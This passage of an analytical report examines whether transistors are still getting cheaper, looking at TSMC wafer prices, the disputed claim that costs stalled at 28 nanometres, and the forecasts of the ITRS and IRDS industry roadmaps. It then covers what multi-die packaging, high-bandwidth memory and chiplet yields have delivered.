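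N3 has also become more expensive since its launch. 董's August 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, reported that TSMC had raised some N3 prices by up to 15 per cent in mid-2026, and that N2 started at $30,000 a wafer, still 10 to 20 per cent above N3. A transistor therefore probably costs about the same on either process today. But a transistor on N2 probably costs more than one on N3 did in its early days, perhaps by a quarter or more. TechNode's report puts the expected price of a 1.4-nanometre wafer at up to $45,000. At that price, with TSMC's 1.2-fold gain in chip density, a transistor would cost 25 per cent more than on N2.

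Prices on existing nodes are also rising. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that TSMC planned to raise the base price of advanced nodes by 5 to 10 per cent in 2027, and to charge a further 10 to 15 per cent to high-performance customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers began to receive notices in November of increases of 10 to more than 20 per cent from TSMC and other manufacturers. By contrast, a quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices cited by Flamm fell by between 8 and 16 per cent every year from 2005 to 2010.

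A higher wafer price may not reflect a higher production cost. *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, an unsigned web article from Live in the Future, gives TSMC's gross margin for the second quarter of 2026 as a record 67.7 per cent, so production costs took up only about a third of its revenue. The Japanese newcomer Rapidus plans to charge around $20,000 for a comparable wafer in 2027, according to Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. Rapidus may be willing to lose money to win customers, but its price hints that scarcity accounts for part of TSMC's. The distinction makes no difference to buyers, but it matters for judging whether the technology still makes transistors cheaper, and the wafer reports cannot separate production costs from the effect of scarcity.

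### The claim that costs stalled at 28 nanometres

Some engineers date the end of cheaper transistors much earlier. In a short course at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), Milind Shah of Google said that the cost of a transistor used to fall by about 30 per cent with each generation, but that this stopped at 28 nanometres and the cost now "remains flat gen over gen". TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres around 2012, so on Shah's account transistors had not become cheaper for more than a decade.

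The quotation comes from an account by Zvi Or-Bach, who had made the same claim in 2014. He runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops three-dimensional chips and would benefit if ordinary shrinking stopped being economical. His account gives none of the wafer prices, yields or chip designs behind Shah's statement. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's figures as the cost of 100 million gates and says that this cost had increased since 28 nanometres, which is a stronger claim than "flat". Google designs its own chips, so Shah may well have seen real price quotes, but outsiders cannot check them.

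Well before Shah spoke, buyers were complaining publicly that their manufacturing costs had stopped falling or were falling much more slowly. Flamm records such complaints from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and waited five years after their first 28-nanometre graphics chips before moving to a new node. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres.

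Intel's figures, by contrast, show the cost per transistor falling by 22 per cent a year between 2012 and 2014, the fastest rate in the series. Intel manufactured its own processors, so it was reporting its own costs rather than a price that included a supplier's profit, but it also had a reason to reassure its shareholders. The rate did not last. Intel's next node took about five years, so even if it had cut the cost by 39 per cent again, the fall would have been only 9 per cent a year.

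Live in the Future also estimates that the cost of a billion transistors fell after 28 nanometres, from $2.77 in 2011 to $0.97 on N3 in 2022, although the article cites Shah as corroboration. It used the manufacturers' best densities for logic, which make the cost look lower. For the step from 7 nanometres to N5, it estimates that the wafer price rose by 60 per cent and density by 88 per cent, so the cost per transistor fell by 15 per cent. Patel and Ahmad report that logic density actually rose by closer to 52 per cent, which would mean that the cost rose by 5 per cent.

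WikiChip Fuse's hypothetical chip, part logic and part SRAM, is a fairer test. Between the 16-nanometre process and N3, it shrank by a factor of 5.8, while the wafer price rose by a factor of 4.3 on Live in the Future's estimates. The cost per transistor would then have fallen by about a quarter in eight years, or 3 to 4 per cent a year. The inputs are rough, but a very slow decline seems more likely than none at all, though other costs could cancel it out.

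Design is the largest of those costs. A company moving a product to a new node must redo much of the design and buy a new set of masks, the patterned plates through which the lithography machine projects light. Flamm quotes an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004, $170 million at 28 nanometres and $270 million at 14 to 16 nanometres. Live in the Future cites $542 million for N5. TechNode reports $725 million for bringing 2-nanometre technology from research to mass production. That is far too little for developing the process itself but about right for one chip design.

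Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and each $30,000 wafer yields 600 small working chips. The silicon in each chip then costs $50. Design adds another $50 per chip if the company sells ten million, but only $5 if it sells 100 million. Flamm uses the distinction between processing and design costs to reconcile two charts from 2015. One, from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries, shows transistor costs and probably covers processing alone. The other shows the cost per gate rising below 28 nanometres and probably includes the customer's design and masks.

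### What price indexes add

Economists have tried to settle this question using quality-adjusted prices of finished chips. One method, the matched-model index, tracks the price of the same chip from one period to the next. The other, the hedonic index, statistically estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a chip, then calculates how quickly the price of a fixed set of characteristics falls.

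The two methods gave very different results for Intel's processors. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) used a hedonic index to calculate that prices fell by 43 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013, while the official US index showed a fall of only 8 per cent a year. In the Federal Reserve version of the paper, they attribute the gap to Intel no longer cutting a chip's list price much as it aged. If a better chip is launched at the same price as the old one, the buyer gets more for the money, but an index that follows each chip separately records no change.

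Flamm accepts that the quality of chips matters but rejects the conclusion that their prices kept falling as fast as before. He argues that this result most likely comes from leaving out characteristics that affect both what a chip can do and what it costs to make, such as the number of cores and the size of the on-chip memory. His own matched-model index of Intel's list prices fell by more than 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s and by less than 10 per cent a year after 2009. Price declines slowed for other products too. The contract price of Korean DRAM, the main memory of most computers, fell by about 38 per cent a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years.

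Performance data make the 43 per cent hard to accept. Flamm found that the scores of Intel's desktop processors on standard test programs improved by about 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s, but by only 17 to 25 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016. If chip prices had stayed constant, the later gains would mean that the price of performance fell by 15 to 20 per cent a year. For it to fall by 43 per cent, the chips would also have had to become much cheaper every year, but Intel was holding its list prices steady.

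Even a correct index of this kind would not refute Shah, because it measures what buyers get for their money, not what a transistor costs to make. Better design can lower the price of performance while transistors stay just as expensive, which is what Dally expects. Changes in profit margins can also move the index. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* points out that Intel dominated its market, so falling prices could reflect thinner margins as well as cheaper manufacturing.

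### Factories and researchers

A leading-edge factory cost around $10 billion in 2017, according to *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017). Under Rock's law, such a factory would now cost almost $50 billion. TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown to $265 billion for up to twelve facilities, including two for packaging, an average of about $22 billion each. Factories differ too much in size for a precise comparison, but their cost seems to have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Wafer prices already include the cost of the factory, so it is not an extra cost per transistor. It does limit which companies can compete. McLellan counted four companies with leading-edge logic factories in 2017, and GlobalFoundries dropped out the following year.

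Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing chip firms' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and assumed that density had grown at a steady 35 per cent a year. Density has grown far more slowly since 2020, so unless research spending has fallen, each doubling now takes even more effort than they estimated.

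### Gargini's reply on wafer volume

In a 2017 keynote that McLellan reported, Gargini said that all such comparisons leave out the number of wafers a factory produces. A factory costs nearly as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full. McLellan put the depreciation of a modern one at about $50 a second, or $1.6 billion a year. At 50,000 wafers a month, that adds about $2,600 to the cost of each wafer, and at half the output, $5,300. A node that looks too expensive when it is new can therefore pay for itself if enough customers adopt it.

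The argument would fail if customers had deserted the newest nodes. People in the industry joked at the time that "7nm is for 7 companies, and 5nm is for 5 companies", meaning that fewer customers would use each new node. N3 seemed to fit that prediction. It arrived late, and Gwennap reported in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that TSMC had trimmed its targets for density, speed and power by about 10 per cent. Patel and Ahmad expected many firms to stay on N5 for a long time.

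Demand turned out much stronger. TechNode reports that Apple, MediaTek, Qualcomm, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had booked N2 capacity by June 2025. 董 adds Nvidia and Intel, and reports that TSMC's advanced factories are full. PhoneArena's *Move to 2nm process node will have TSMC raking in the dough* reports more finished designs for N2 in its first two years than for N3 or N5 in theirs. So Gargini, not the joke, was right about the number of buyers, though according to 董 Apple and Nvidia have taken nearly all of the N2 and N3 output between them.

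However, volume has not made transistors much cheaper. The wafer prices in the calculations above come from factories running at full capacity, so they already include the benefit Gargini described. Higher volume can still reduce each chip's share of the design cost, but this helps only companies that sell chips in very large numbers. These companies are also paying for N2's power savings, not just its transistor count. Sellers of cheap chips are less able to absorb higher wafer prices. TechSpot reports that some Taiwanese designers would rather drop products or leave whole markets than absorb next year's prices.

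## Industry roadmaps and Gargini's case for heterogeneous integration

Gargini made his point about wafer volume as chairman of the industry's roadmap, a shared plan that sets technical targets up to 15 years ahead. Manufacturers kept up with the roadmap's density targets until about 2020 but have since fallen far short of the pace set in 2015. Gargini's argument depends on stacked logic, which has been delayed from the 2020s to the 2030s. Even if it arrives on time, the targets he published in 2021 imply that logic density will double about every four years, not every two.

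### How the industry writes a roadmap

A semiconductor roadmap consists mainly of tables listing the dimensions, voltages and other properties that chips will need in each future year if progress is to continue. The accompanying text describes the obstacles. *Roadmapping of Nanoelectronics for the New Electronics Industry* (Gargini, Balestra and Hayashi, 2021) traces the practice to 1991, when American companies, universities and government bodies agreed to write down what the industry would need over the next 15 years. Eleven working groups produced the first national roadmap in 1992, and new editions followed in 1994 and 1997. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

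The last ITRS covered 2015. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), has the support of the IEEE, the professional association for electrical engineers. Thirteen teams write chapters on subjects such as lithography, packaging and factory operation. They revise the roadmap thoroughly every two years and make smaller changes in between. The newest edition listed on IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page is the 2025 update.

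The targets are what engineers would have to achieve to keep the trend going, whether or not anyone will pay for the work. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), the chapter on logic and memory, describes its proposed solutions as "meant to stimulate but not limit research", and its title page states that the roadmap disregards commercial considerations about individual products.

Gargini explained the 15-year horizon in his 2017 keynote. Universities and laboratories need about ten years to turn an idea into a working device, and manufacturers and equipment makers then need several more to produce it reliably in volume. A company can spend more on people and equipment, he said, "but you can't buy more time". The industry also has to settle on one solution, because manufacturers, equipment makers and materials suppliers depend on one another. For the next five years, by contrast, the IRDS compares its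 projections with what manufacturers are doing.

His best example is the insulating layer under the gate. Dennard's rule required this layer to get thinner with every generation, and by 1996 the industry could see that it would be too thin by 2005 at the latest. At about one nanometre, electrons leak through it. Intel worked with imec, a Belgian research institute, on replacing the usual material with hafnium oxide. This has a higher dielectric constant ("high-k"), so a three-nanometre layer controls the transistor as well as one nanometre of the old material. According to McLellan, imec had the new gate working by 2007.

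Gargini and colleagues credit the ITRS with saving the industry through this and similar work. They estimate that it cut the time needed to bring a major transistor innovation into production from about 25 years to less than half that. Gargini, who titled his chairman's editorial for the 2023 IRDS *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, is not a neutral judge of his own committee, and Intel had strong reasons to solve the problem without a roadmap. Still, the warning came nearly a decade before the old material failed, which was about as long as the replacement took to develop.

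### Why Moore's law does not require smaller transistors

Gargini starts by distinguishing Moore's law from Dennard scaling. Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, which manufacturers can increase without making each one smaller, whereas Dennard scaling requires smaller transistors. For decades manufacturers pursued both by shrinking transistors, so people came to treat them as one law. When Dennard scaling broke down and clock speeds stalled, many concluded that Moore's law had ended too. Gargini sees multicore processors as evidence that it continued, since manufacturers still had more transistors to use each generation.

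He made the same case in a 2017 article for an IEEE journal, *How to Successfully Overcome Inflection Points, or Long Live Moore's Law*. Moore's 1975 paper supports his main point, as it attributed much of the early growth to larger dies and less wasted space. But Moore's 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip that minimised the cost of each component. By that standard, a second layer of transistors continues the law only if it costs less than placing the same transistors side by side.

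Gargini divides the history of scaling into three eras:

| Era | Dates in the 2017 keynote | How chips improved |
|---|---|---|
| Geometrical scaling | 1975–2003 | Smaller transistors at lower voltages |
| Equivalent scaling | 2003–2021 | New materials and transistor shapes |
| 3D power scaling | 2021 to 2030 or later | Stacked transistors that use less energy |

Equivalent scaling includes the high-k gate, the finFET and strained silicon, in which a stretched or squeezed crystal lets charge move more easily. These changes gave designers roughly the same gains as simple shrinking would have, although Dennard scaling was over and heat still limited clock speed.

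The third era began with flash memory, which keeps data without power. Manufacturers found it increasingly hard to shrink the cells on a flat chip, and in 2014 several announced that they would build upwards. By 2021 they were stacking more than 100 cells. Because stacking added so many cells, they could return to a coarser manufacturing process than the one used for the last flat chips, even though this made each cell larger. The 2020 IRDS forecast that flash chips would have 128 to 192 layers in 2025. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had already exceeded that by November 2024, when it announced mass production of a 321-layer chip.

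Gargini expects logic to be built vertically too. In a 2017 talk, he said that manufacturers can control the thickness of a deposited film much more accurately than the width of a printed line, so vertical features are easier to make precisely. Logic, memory and other functions would first share a package and later a single die. Gargini and colleagues estimate that combining different technologies on one die takes one or two generations longer to develop than combining them in a package.

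The IEEE's separate Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap defines heterogeneous integration as the integration of separately manufactured components into a higher-level assembly, according to Beica (2026) in *Heterogeneous Integration*, a talk for the chipmaker Rapidus. Only the package version strictly meets this definition. Beica describes a shift "from scaling transistors to scaling systems", partly because systems now need technologies that "do not belong on the same process node". If so, putting those technologies on one die may not be the right goal, though it is possible in some cases. Intel (2023) reported building silicon transistors together with transistors made of gallium nitride, a material suited to handling power, on a single wafer.

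Gargini does not expect stacking to continue indefinitely either. Once there is no room for more devices, he and his colleagues look to storing more data in each one, as flash already does with up to four bits per cell, and, from the 2030s, to other computing architectures. They also write that designers can no longer rely on one general-purpose solution and need different architectures for specific problems. Dally holds a similar view but thinks the time for specialised architectures has already come.

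### Moore's remark about separate packages

Moore's 1965 article includes the idea of assembling a system from separate parts. In a passage about design costs, he wrote that a company could spread the cost of engineering over many identical items, or find flexible ways to design large functions so that no single product bore too much of it. He also suggested that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected", which a manufacturer could combine into many kinds of equipment quickly and cheaply.

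This is a good argument for chiplets, dies designed to work together in one package, because a company can reuse the same die in several products. It is a weaker argument that packaging continues Moore's law, because engineers in 1965 already built computers by connecting separately packaged parts on circuit boards, and Moore did not count all the components in a computer as one circuit.

Intel has used the term "Moore's law" even more broadly. In an essay, Ann Kelleher, then its head of technology development, promised that Intel would maintain Moore's law through "innovation in process, in packaging and in architecture". If improvements in architecture count, almost any progress in computing would seem to count too, and the law could hardly fail.

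### Why logic is harder to stack than flash

Flash became cheaper as manufacturers added layers because they form the cells in every layer at once. They deposit the whole stack of films, etch holes down through it and fill the holes. An extra layer therefore adds little to the cost. The 2015 ITRS compared this method with stacking finished layers, which repeats the expensive steps for each layer.

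Logic does not have the same regular pattern. Each layer needs its own connections, so the manufacturer has to print much of each layer separately. If a second layer doubles both the number of transistors and the cost of processing the wafer, the cost per transistor stays the same. Stacking n-type and p-type transistors in pairs avoids some of the repetition, but no manufacturer has yet shown what this would cost in volume production.

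Processors also produce more heat than flash memory, because most flash cells are idle at any moment while the transistors in a busy processor switch constantly. Suppose a new node doubles the number of transistors per unit area by stacking them. If it also cuts the energy each one uses by 25 to 30 per cent, as N2 did, each square millimetre still produces 1.4 to 1.5 times as much heat at the same speed (2 × 0.70 to 2 × 0.75). Unless cooling improves, the chip has to run more slowly or leave some of its circuits idle.

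The ITRS had already identified this problem for phones in 2015. The number of gates was doubling at each node while the power budget stayed the same, limiting how many gates could work at once. Gargini and colleagues concede that placing gates closer together now does little for performance, because power is the constraint. Tom Conte, an engineer who co-led an IEEE initiative to rethink computing, complained in an interview quoted by HPCwire that since 2005 "we've been getting more transistors but they're really not all that much better". Gargini would be right about Moore's law if transistor counts kept rising, but that would not show that the transistors were much better.

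### Forecasts before 2015

The early roadmaps were too cautious. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, shows that the 1994 edition forecast that dimensions would shrink to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but manufacturers achieved this every two. Dimensions therefore fell by 16 per cent a year instead of 11. The roadmap may have contributed to the faster pace by giving companies a schedule to beat.

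The 2001 edition forecast that the three-year cycle would return after 2004, when half the spacing of the finest wires in a processor would be 90 nanometres. Four more steps would bring that figure to 22 nanometres in 2016, and the same schedule would have reached 18 nanometres in late 2017. The "5-nanometre" chips of 2020 have wires every 36 nanometres, and half of that is 18. The forecast was therefore only two or three years too early after nearly two decades. Most people missed this because the node names had become so much smaller than the actual dimensions.

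A columnist for the packaging website 3D InCites was much less impressed by the industry's forecasts. *IFTLE 435 The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap* (2019) shows a graph of projections from the 1997 roadmap alongside seven years of revisions. The columnist also recalls that Intel, IBM and others announced in 2007 and 2008 that they were ready to make three-dimensional chips, when they were many years away. He doubts that anyone can predict technology 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2001 forecast for wire spacing suggests that this is too sweeping, but that forecast extended a trend the industry already knew how to follow. Gargini's case now depends on predicting when a new kind of structure will enter production, which is harder.

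### What the ITRS expected after 2015

The final ITRS attracted attention mainly for predicting that transistors would stop shrinking. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that shrinking them would no longer make economic sense after 2021. The forecast concerned gate length. SemiWiki notes that the 2013 edition projected that gates would keep getting shorter, whereas the 2015 edition had them level off at around 10 nanometres because shortening them further would cost too much.

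Gates shrank more slowly than forecast, and the date when they were expected to stop shrinking was pushed later. The 2020 IRDS gave a gate length of 18 nanometres for 2020 and 16 for 2022, and projected that it would level off at 12 in 2028. Transistor density also kept rising after 2021, because it depends on the spacing of gates and wires as well as gate length.

In 2016 Gargini told *Nature* that, even with extreme effort, features would reach a limit of two to three nanometres in the early 2020s. He asked whether something only about ten atoms across would be a device at all. Wires and gates are still much larger than that. In 2021 he and his colleagues put the limit for features at around seven or eight nanometres and expected chips to reach it within the following decade.

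The 2015 edition also set targets for each new node, with a node due every two to three years. The targets are consistent with one another. If the area of a chip halves and the wafer costs 25 per cent more, the die costs 37.5 per cent less (1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625). TSMC's last two steps compare with these targets as follows, based on its mixed chip of logic, memory and analogue circuits and the estimated wafer prices discussed earlier.

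| | ITRS target per node | N5 to N3E | N3E to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between nodes | 2–3 years | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| Area of the same chip | more than 50% smaller | 23% smaller | 13% smaller |
| Energy at the same speed | more than 50% lower | 34% lower | 25–30% lower |
| Price of a wafer | less than 25% higher | about 35% higher | 10–66% higher |
| Cost of the same chip | 35–40% lower | about 4% higher | between 4% lower and 44% higher |

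TSMC missed nearly every target, and by more for area than for energy. At first, however, its density kept pace. WikiChip Fuse's hypothetical chip shrank from 255 to 56 square millimetres between TSMC's 16-nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2015, and N5 in 2020. Density therefore doubled about every 2.3 years, well within the ITRS's range. Over the next five years, it rose by only about half. Gargini was justified in saying in 2017 that Moore's law was continuing, but wrong to expect it to continue for another 10 to 15 years, at least for transistors on a flat die.

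The early IRDS white papers were even less accurate on gate spacing. Design & Reuse reported that they projected dies would keep getting cheaper until about 2024, after which gate spacing would stay at 24 nanometres. The 2020 edition set a target of 45 nanometres for 2025, and its target for 2034 was still 38.

Gate-all-around transistors also arrived late. HPCwire reported that the ITRS expected manufacturers to move to them, and possibly to vertical nanowires, in about 2019. The ITRS was right that gate-all-around transistors would replace the finFET, but they came about three to six years later than it expected. Samsung shipped its first gate-all-around chips in 2022, and TSMC began volume production in late 2025. No manufacturer sells logic built with vertical nanowires, in which current would flow up through the chip instead of across it.

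### What the targets in Gargini's 2021 paper imply

The 2021 paper reproduces the targets of the 2020 IRDS in Gargini's three-number notation for nodes, which makes it possible to calculate how quickly the roadmap expects logic density to grow. If a logic cell always has the same number of wires and gates, then:

density ∝ layers ÷ (gate spacing × wire spacing)

For 2025, the calculation is (48 × 36) ÷ (45 × 20) = 1.92, so density would be 1.92 times its 2020 level.

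| Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Wire spacing (nm) | Layers | Implied logic density | TSMC's logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 48 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 (N5) |
| 2022 | 45 | 24 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6–1.7 (N3) |
| 2025 | 45 | 20 | 1 | 1.9 | about 1.9–2.0 (N2) |
| 2028 | 40 | 16 | 1 | 2.7 | about 2.4 (A14, planned) |
| 2031 | 38 | 16 | 2 | 5.7 | – |
| 2034 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 11.4 | – |

The first five years of the forecast match TSMC's figures almost exactly, though TSMC may have achieved the same density differently, since it can also redesign its cells. Manufacturers plan their nodes years in advance, so a 2020 forecast for 2022 or 2025 could draw on existing plans, which makes the match less impressive. By 2028, TSMC's plans fall somewhat short of the target.

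After 2028, almost all of the projected growth comes from stacking. The gate spacing shrinks by 5 per cent and the wire spacing not at all, while the number of layers rises to four. In 2017 Gargini expected the era of three-dimensional logic to begin in 2021, but three years later the roadmap put the first two-layer logic in 2031. That date still looks possible, because manufacturers have built stacked transistors in the laboratory, though they have given no production date. Going from two layers to four in another three years would be much faster than anything they have demonstrated.

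Even if they manage it, an 11.4-fold increase over 14 years means density doubles every four years, whereas doubling every two years would multiply it by 128. Gargini and colleagues write that Moore's law "is still valid today" and will hold for at least ten more years, but their own targets for logic imply half its usual pace. Larger packages could make up the shortfall in transistors per system, which is why heterogeneous integration matters so much to Gargini's case.

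Some of the other long-range figures in the paper are extrapolations of past trends. It projects that the clock speed of mobile processors will rise by about a third every three years from 2022 and reach 11.5 gigahertz in 2034, although it also explains that heat has held clock speeds to a few gigahertz. Its forecast for server processors is 62 cores in 2025 and never more than 70, but AMD launched one with 192 cores in 2024, assembled from several dies. The roadmap underestimated what packaging would make possible and predicted vertical logic too early.

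### Coordination without a shared schedule

The ITRS ended partly because the companies with the most to contribute lost interest. Semiconductor Digest explains that only a few firms were still developing leading-edge processes, each with its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare plans with competitors. Customers such as Apple and Qualcomm had also begun to decide what chips should do. Vice's *Moore's Law Gets an Expiration Date* quotes the analyst Dan Hutcheson as saying that companies "don't want to sit in a room" and discuss their needs. For this reason, Gargini designed the IRDS to start from the needs of applications such as data centres and phones.

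Density grew quickly in the five years after the last ITRS, so a few manufacturers could evidently coordinate with their suppliers without a detailed public schedule. But they may still have been using research that earlier editions prompted. If development takes 15 years, the effect of weaker coordination would not appear until about 2030.

Heterogeneous integration involves many more companies than shrinking transistors does. A single package can contain processors from one manufacturer and memory from another, while other firms supply the base, the connections and the cooling. These parts have to fit together and be ready at the same time, so a shared schedule would be more useful here than it now is for shrinking transistors.

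In March 2026 a group led by Intel published a perspective, *The Heterogeneous Integration of Electronic Components*, in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Heterogeneous Integration Through Industry Roadmap Improvements* (2026), it argues that the Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap gives a useful overview but has no quantified, dated projections for critical properties and does not consistently identify the research needed to meet long-term goals. The group also found gaps in the plans for power delivery, cooling and connections between dies. Two of the co-authors, William Chen of the packaging company ASE and Wilmer Bottoms of Third Millennium Test Solutions, have helped to lead the roadmap.

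They propose roadmaps that always look 20 years ahead, with projections for individual devices and for whole applications. They also want engineers to use detailed computer models to test a package's performance and reliability before building it. The next edition may do some of this. IEEE's *Co-Design for Heterogeneous Integration* (2026), a draft chapter dated the same month, has a section of projections for the physical design of packages.

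The roadmap has not yet set dated targets for integration, so nobody can check its integration forecasts as they can check those for wire spacing or transistor density. Gargini's claim that packaging can extend Moore's law therefore has to be judged by what companies have already built.

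## What chips assembled from several dies have delivered

The largest multi-die packages now hold more than 300 billion transistors, and TSMC plans to quadruple the maximum size of its packages between 2024 and 2028. If chip designers fill them, the number of transistors per package will keep up with Moore's two-year doubling during those years. But most of that growth will come from using more silicon, which doesn't make transistors cheaper. The extra dies also need power and cooling.

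### Three ways to join dies

In an ordinary package, solder bumps connect the die to a substrate, a small board whose wires are much coarser than those on silicon, so two dies on one substrate can exchange data through only a limited number of connections. Three other methods join dies more closely.

TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") places dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring between the dies and the substrate. *Hetero Integration Development* (Wu, 2023), a talk by an AMD vice-president, describes an early product of this kind from 2011, a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the customer can configure). Xilinx built it by putting four 28-nanometre dies on a 65-nanometre silicon interposer. The dies had far more connections to one another than to the circuit board. About 200,000 tiny solder bumps (microbumps) joined the dies to the interposer,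 20,000 larger bumps joined the interposer to the substrate, and 2,000 solder balls joined the package to the circuit board.

The largest accelerators use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry signals between neighbouring dies and the rest of the interposer is a cheaper organic material. Intel's rival technology, EMIB, places similar bridges in the substrate. On Intel's current Granite Rapids server processors, the bumps over these bridges are 45 micrometres apart. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel has validated a spacing of about 36 micrometres and is testing 25. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely.

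The second method stacks dies and joins them with microbumps. Signals pass through each die along vertical wires called through-silicon vias. Solder limits how closely the connections can be spaced here too, but the wires are much shorter.

Hybrid bonding, the third method, uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces flat and bonds the copper pads of one die directly to those of the other. AMD's V-Cache processors use it to attach a memory die through pads 9 micrometres apart, which raises one level of on-chip memory from 32 to 96 megabytes. Connection density varies with the inverse square of the spacing, so pads 9 micrometres apart allow 25 times as many connections per unit area as bumps 45 micrometres apart. TSMC calls its version SoIC and plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of stacks made on N2.

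Dies that are closer together also need less energy to exchange data. Sending a signal means charging a wire, which takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance multiplied by the square of the voltage. The energy figures in this table are rough estimates for the wire alone, assuming 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and a signal of half a volt. The circuits at each end use additional energy, which makes up most of the total in the shortest connections.

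| | Side by side on an interposer | Stacked with solder | Hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of connections | 45 µm, with 25 µm in tests | about 25 µm at best | 9 µm |
| Connections per mm² | 500 to 1,600 | up to 1,600 | 12,000 |
| Length of wire | 1.5 to 6.5 mm | under 1 mm | about 0.05 mm |
| Energy per bit to charge the wire | 0.08 to 0.3 picojoules | under 0.05 picojoules | under 0.003 picojoules |
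| Bandwidth | 10 TB/s between Blackwell's two dies | 2.75 TB/s from one memory stack in Nvidia's Rubin | 25 times as much per mm² as 45 µm bumps, at the same signal speed |

The dies of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU can exchange 10 terabytes per second, more than five times the 1.8 terabytes per second that each GPU can exchange with others over NVLink. Nvidia designed the link between the dies for its own dies only. UCIe, an open standard, is meant to let companies combine chiplets from different suppliers. Beica reports that the standard's third version, released in August 2025, doubled the maximum speed of each connection to 64 billion transfers a second, but expects the leading AI products to keep using their own internal links.

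### High-bandwidth memory

Nearly every large AI accelerator depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several DRAM dies stacked on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Manufacturers make DRAM by a different process from logic, so in most computers it sits in separate packages on the circuit board. An HBM stack instead sits next to the processor on the interposer.

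HBM is fast mainly because its interface is so wide. The current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. That many wires fit on an interposer but not on a circuit board. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has eight stacks of twelve DRAM dies each. Together they hold 288 gigabytes and deliver up to 22 terabytes per second, which is 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, according to Nvidia. Each connection therefore carries about 10.7 gigabits a second. AMD's competing MI455X reaches 23.3 terabytes per second with twelve stacks, so each connection needs to carry only about 7.6 gigabits a second.

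This bandwidth matters because a language model has to read its weights and its record of the conversation from memory repeatedly as it generates text, and faster arithmetic helps little if that data arrives late.

Adding memory stacks also compensates for slow progress in DRAM itself. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) points out that AMD increased the number of stacks from eight to twelve and got only 1.5 times the memory of its previous accelerator. The capacity of each stack did not increase.

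Ahmad and colleagues estimate that the wide interface to HBM takes up about 16 per cent of Rubin's die area. The chip designer Marvell proposes moving much of this circuitry into the base die of the memory stack, which it says would free about 60 per cent of the space the interface occupies. On a chip like Rubin, that would be nearly a tenth of the die. The move would also shorten the wires across the interposer from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres. Nvidia has announced custom HBM for Feynman, a later generation of GPUs.

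### Why smaller dies waste less silicon

If defects fall at random on a wafer and any defect ruins a die, the share of working dies is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies work (e^(−0.8)), compared with about 82 per cent of 200-square-millimetre dies (e^(−0.2)). Splitting the large die into four smaller ones wastes much less silicon, but only if the company tests the small dies before assembly. The chance that four untested dies all work is 0.82 to the fourth power, or about 45 per cent, the same as for the large die.

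Splitting a chip into several dies also has drawbacks, because the links between the dies take up space and some packages fail during assembly. In a hypothetical design, the links make each small die 10 per cent larger and 2 per cent of packages fail.

| Wafer area needed for one working product | One 800 mm² die | Four smaller dies |
|---|---|---|
| From die yield alone | 1,780 mm² | 980 mm² |
| With 10 per cent more area for links | – | 1,100 mm² |
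| With 2 per cent of packages lost in assembly | – | 1,120 mm² |

If a wafer costs $20,000, one of the prices reported for N3, the silicon costs about $500 for the single die and $320 for the four small ones together. The four-die design saves money only if the interposer, the assembly and the extra testing cost less than the difference of about $180. A failed assembly also destroys several working dies, along with any memory already attached to them.

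The formula overstates the advantage for processors with many identical cores, because the manufacturer can switch off a defective core and sell the rest of the die. The advantage also shrinks when defect density is lower. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the large die would yield 67 per cent. Yield is therefore a good reason to split up a large chip on a new process, but a weaker one on a mature process.

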